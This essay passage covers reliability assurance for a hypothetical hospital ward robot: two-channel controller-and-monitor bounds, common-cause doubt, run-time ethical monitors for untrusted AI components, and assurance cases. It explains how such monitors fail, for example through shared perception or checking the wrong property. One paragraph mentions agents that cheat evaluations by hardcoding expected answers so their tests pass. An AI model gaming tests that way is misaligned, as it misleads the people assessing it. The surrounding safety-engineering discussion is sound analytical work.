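Call the complex part A and the simple part B. The result takes four steps:

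1. The whole system fails only if A fails and B does not save the situation.
2. A perfect B always saves it, so B must be imperfect.
3. Assume, cautiously, that an imperfect B never helps when A fails.
4. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, the same on every decision. If we already know how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail this time. So we can multiply:

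> P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on 1 decision in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on its next decision is at most 1 in 100,000.

We could not simply multiply if both parts had ordinary failure probabilities, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard cases.

The 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect, in which case the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect. If B is imperfect, then on the cautious assumption in step 3, a fleet making 50,000 decisions a day fails about 50 times a day. The chance of a day without failure is therefore at least 99%, whereas a steady failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would make it only 61%. But if B is imperfect, the outcome would be very bad and would affect every robot at once.

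One condition of the result is that B can act without A's help. On an Airbus flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, though there was fuel elsewhere on board. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. A monitor on the ward would be just as useless if its stop signal passed through the controller it was meant to stop.

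B must also have a safe state to bring about. Shutting down a reactor is safe, but a robot that stops may leave a patient in pain. The bound also covers only B's failures to intervene. If B intervenes needlessly, A cannot correct it, so the hospital needs separate evidence that B will not keep blocking legitimate doses.

### Doubts that A and B share

The multiplication in step 4 requires known probabilities, but the hospital has only beliefs about them. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the engineers of both programs misunderstood what counts as a refusal. If they did, A fails on 1 decision in 10 and B is certainly imperfect. If they did not, A never fails and B is perfect. On average, A's failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and B's probability of imperfection is 1 in 100, as before. But the chance of a system failure can be as high as 1% × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred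 times the product of the two averages, and no better than using A alone.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared doubts by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both parts. They assume that if there is such a fault, the system always fails. The bound becomes

> C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

where the last two probabilities now assume that there is no common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other figures as before, the answer is about 2 in 100,000. They chose that C partly because British nuclear regulators do not normally accept a smaller figure for common faults. A hospital might think there is a 1 in 100 chance that both programs rest on the same misunderstanding. The formula then gives just over 1 in 100, which is worse than A's measured failure rate on its own. The hospital could fall back on that rate, but only if the people who judged the trials did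 not share the misunderstanding.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives bounds that hold however the beliefs are connected. The simplest bound comes from multiplying the claimed probabilities and adding the doubts. If the hospital is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 decision in 1,000, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100, it can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000.

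A probability for the next decision is much harder to obtain. In one of their examples, an assessor is 95% sure that A's figure is below 1 in 100,000 and that B's is below 1 in 100. In the worst case, the remaining 5% of doubt falls on a system that always fails, so the bound is about 1 in 20. If the assessor is also certain that A's figure is no higher than 1 in 1,000 and B's no higher than 1 in 10, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000. Ruling out very high figures with certainty can therefore help more than improving the best estimate.

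### An ethical monitor

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They think aligning opaque models is intractable. On the ward, a learned controller could propose actions, and a small verified monitor could block any that broke the ethical code. Such run-time checks already exist for language models, and the two-channel result suggests how much one might help.

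The monitor has to stay simple for the claim of perfection to be plausible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this point about guards in general, and keeps machine learning out of them because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify. A monitor can easily check for a signed order, but if it has to detect from a patient's face whether he is refusing, it probably needs a neural network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some checks will need more AI, and ask for checkers that differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. Such a checker may be the best engineers can build, but it has a failure probability rather than a probability of perfection, so the simple multiplication no longer applies.

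A monitor can also fail because it shares the controller's perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the same researchers point out that many AI systems build their picture of the world by machine learning, and argue that nobody can assure its accuracy. If the controller's camera mistakes one patient for another and the monitor relies on the same camera, both will accept the wrong dose. Giving the monitor a separate wristband scanner would remove this shared source of error.

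A mistaken code is worse. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll reading above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked exactly as its designers required, but the designers had chosen the wrong property for it to check.

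Likewise, suppose the hospital's code ranks punctual doses above everything else. A perfect monitor would let the robot drive past a man on the floor, and might even stop it from helping him. The bound of 1 in 100,000 would still hold, but only for violations of the code. If the code gave the wrong answer on 1 decision in 10,000 and the controller had learned to follow it, the fleet would wrong patients five times a day, and the monitor would allow it every time. If "failure" means a real wrong, the hospital has to include its doubts about the code in the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which may then be far above 1 in 100.

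### Assurance cases

An inspector can use these judgements only if engineers write them down. An *assurance case*, called a *safety case* when it concerns safety, is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. In *What Is Assurance?*, Rushby lists British air traffic control, defence and railways among the fields that use them. The developer writes the case, and independent assessors decide whether it succeeds.

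For the ward robot, the top claim might be that it will never seriously wrong a patient in its stated conditions of use. With invented figures, the next level could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program obeys the formal rules | A machine-checked proof | 1 in 100,000 |
| The formal rules express the committee's decisions | Attempts to prove what should follow, and nurses' review of examples | 1 in 50 |
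| The proof leaves out nothing on the ward that matters | Trials of the whole robot, and a list of its assumptions | 1 in 50 |
| The committee's code is right for this ward | The committee's reasons, and comments from patients and staff | 1 in 20 |

The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about each claim, even if those doubts depend on each other. Here the sum is about 0.09, which would justify a 0.9 probability of perfection. Perfecting the proof software would not noticeably change the sum. If the doubt about the code were 0.45 instead, the case would justify a probability of only about 0.5.

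The addition is valid only if the top claim follows from the four below it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore want the steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". For instance, if an argument deals with each hazard in turn, someone must also show that the list is complete.

Assurance cases have begun to spread to AI systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US defence department's ethical principles for AI, sets a standard top claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. *E-LENS* (2025) extends assurance cases to AI ethics, starting from what users require. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (May 2026), Stroud put AI safety cases on the same agenda as the assurance of nuclear systems.

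*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners in several industries. Those in safety-critical fields worked with formal frameworks, and one was helping to write a standard for AI in cars, but those in business services mostly improvised. One company spoke of "constant validation" but had no system for it, and a financial analyst treated AI as a junior developer and had several models check each other's work. Another practitioner wanted evaluations to catch agents that cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. An assurance case for the robot needs a claim that the trials excluded this kind of cheating, because otherwise the robot's 10,000 decisions prove little.

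### Are the probabilities guesses?

An obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. Rushby raised it himself in his slides, where he suggested a figure of 1 in 1,000 and then asked, "Why 10⁻³ and not 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴?" His own suggestions support the objection, since the figures for each hazard in the slides are ten times those in his 2009 paper. Strigini and Povyakalo add that experts judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Nobody gets that kind of practice at judging whether software is perfect, let alone whether a robot is ethical.

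The usual reply is that the hospital has to decide anyway. If it lets the robot work alone, it is acting as if the risk were low enough, and writing down a number at least lets someone challenge it. This is right, though people can come to trust a figure such as 0.9 too much once they repeat it without the reasons behind it.

A better reply is that people can test such numbers. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* proposes asking aircraft certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a certain kind of fault, then comparing their estimates with the service records of real systems. Aviation has decades of such records but ethical robots have almost none, so for now this reply is much stronger for aircraft than for robots on the ward.

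The hospital also doesn't need an exact probability of perfection if it works backwards from its decision. To have at least a 90% chance of a flawless first day with all 2,000 robots, it needs that probability to be about 0.84. The committee then only has to decide whether its confidence is above or below 0.84. If some members would choose 0.9 and others 0.5, their disagreement is a good reason not to start with the whole fleet. But three robots make only 75 decisions a night, so with the same trial record, even a probability of 0.5 gives a 99.8% chance of a flawless first night.
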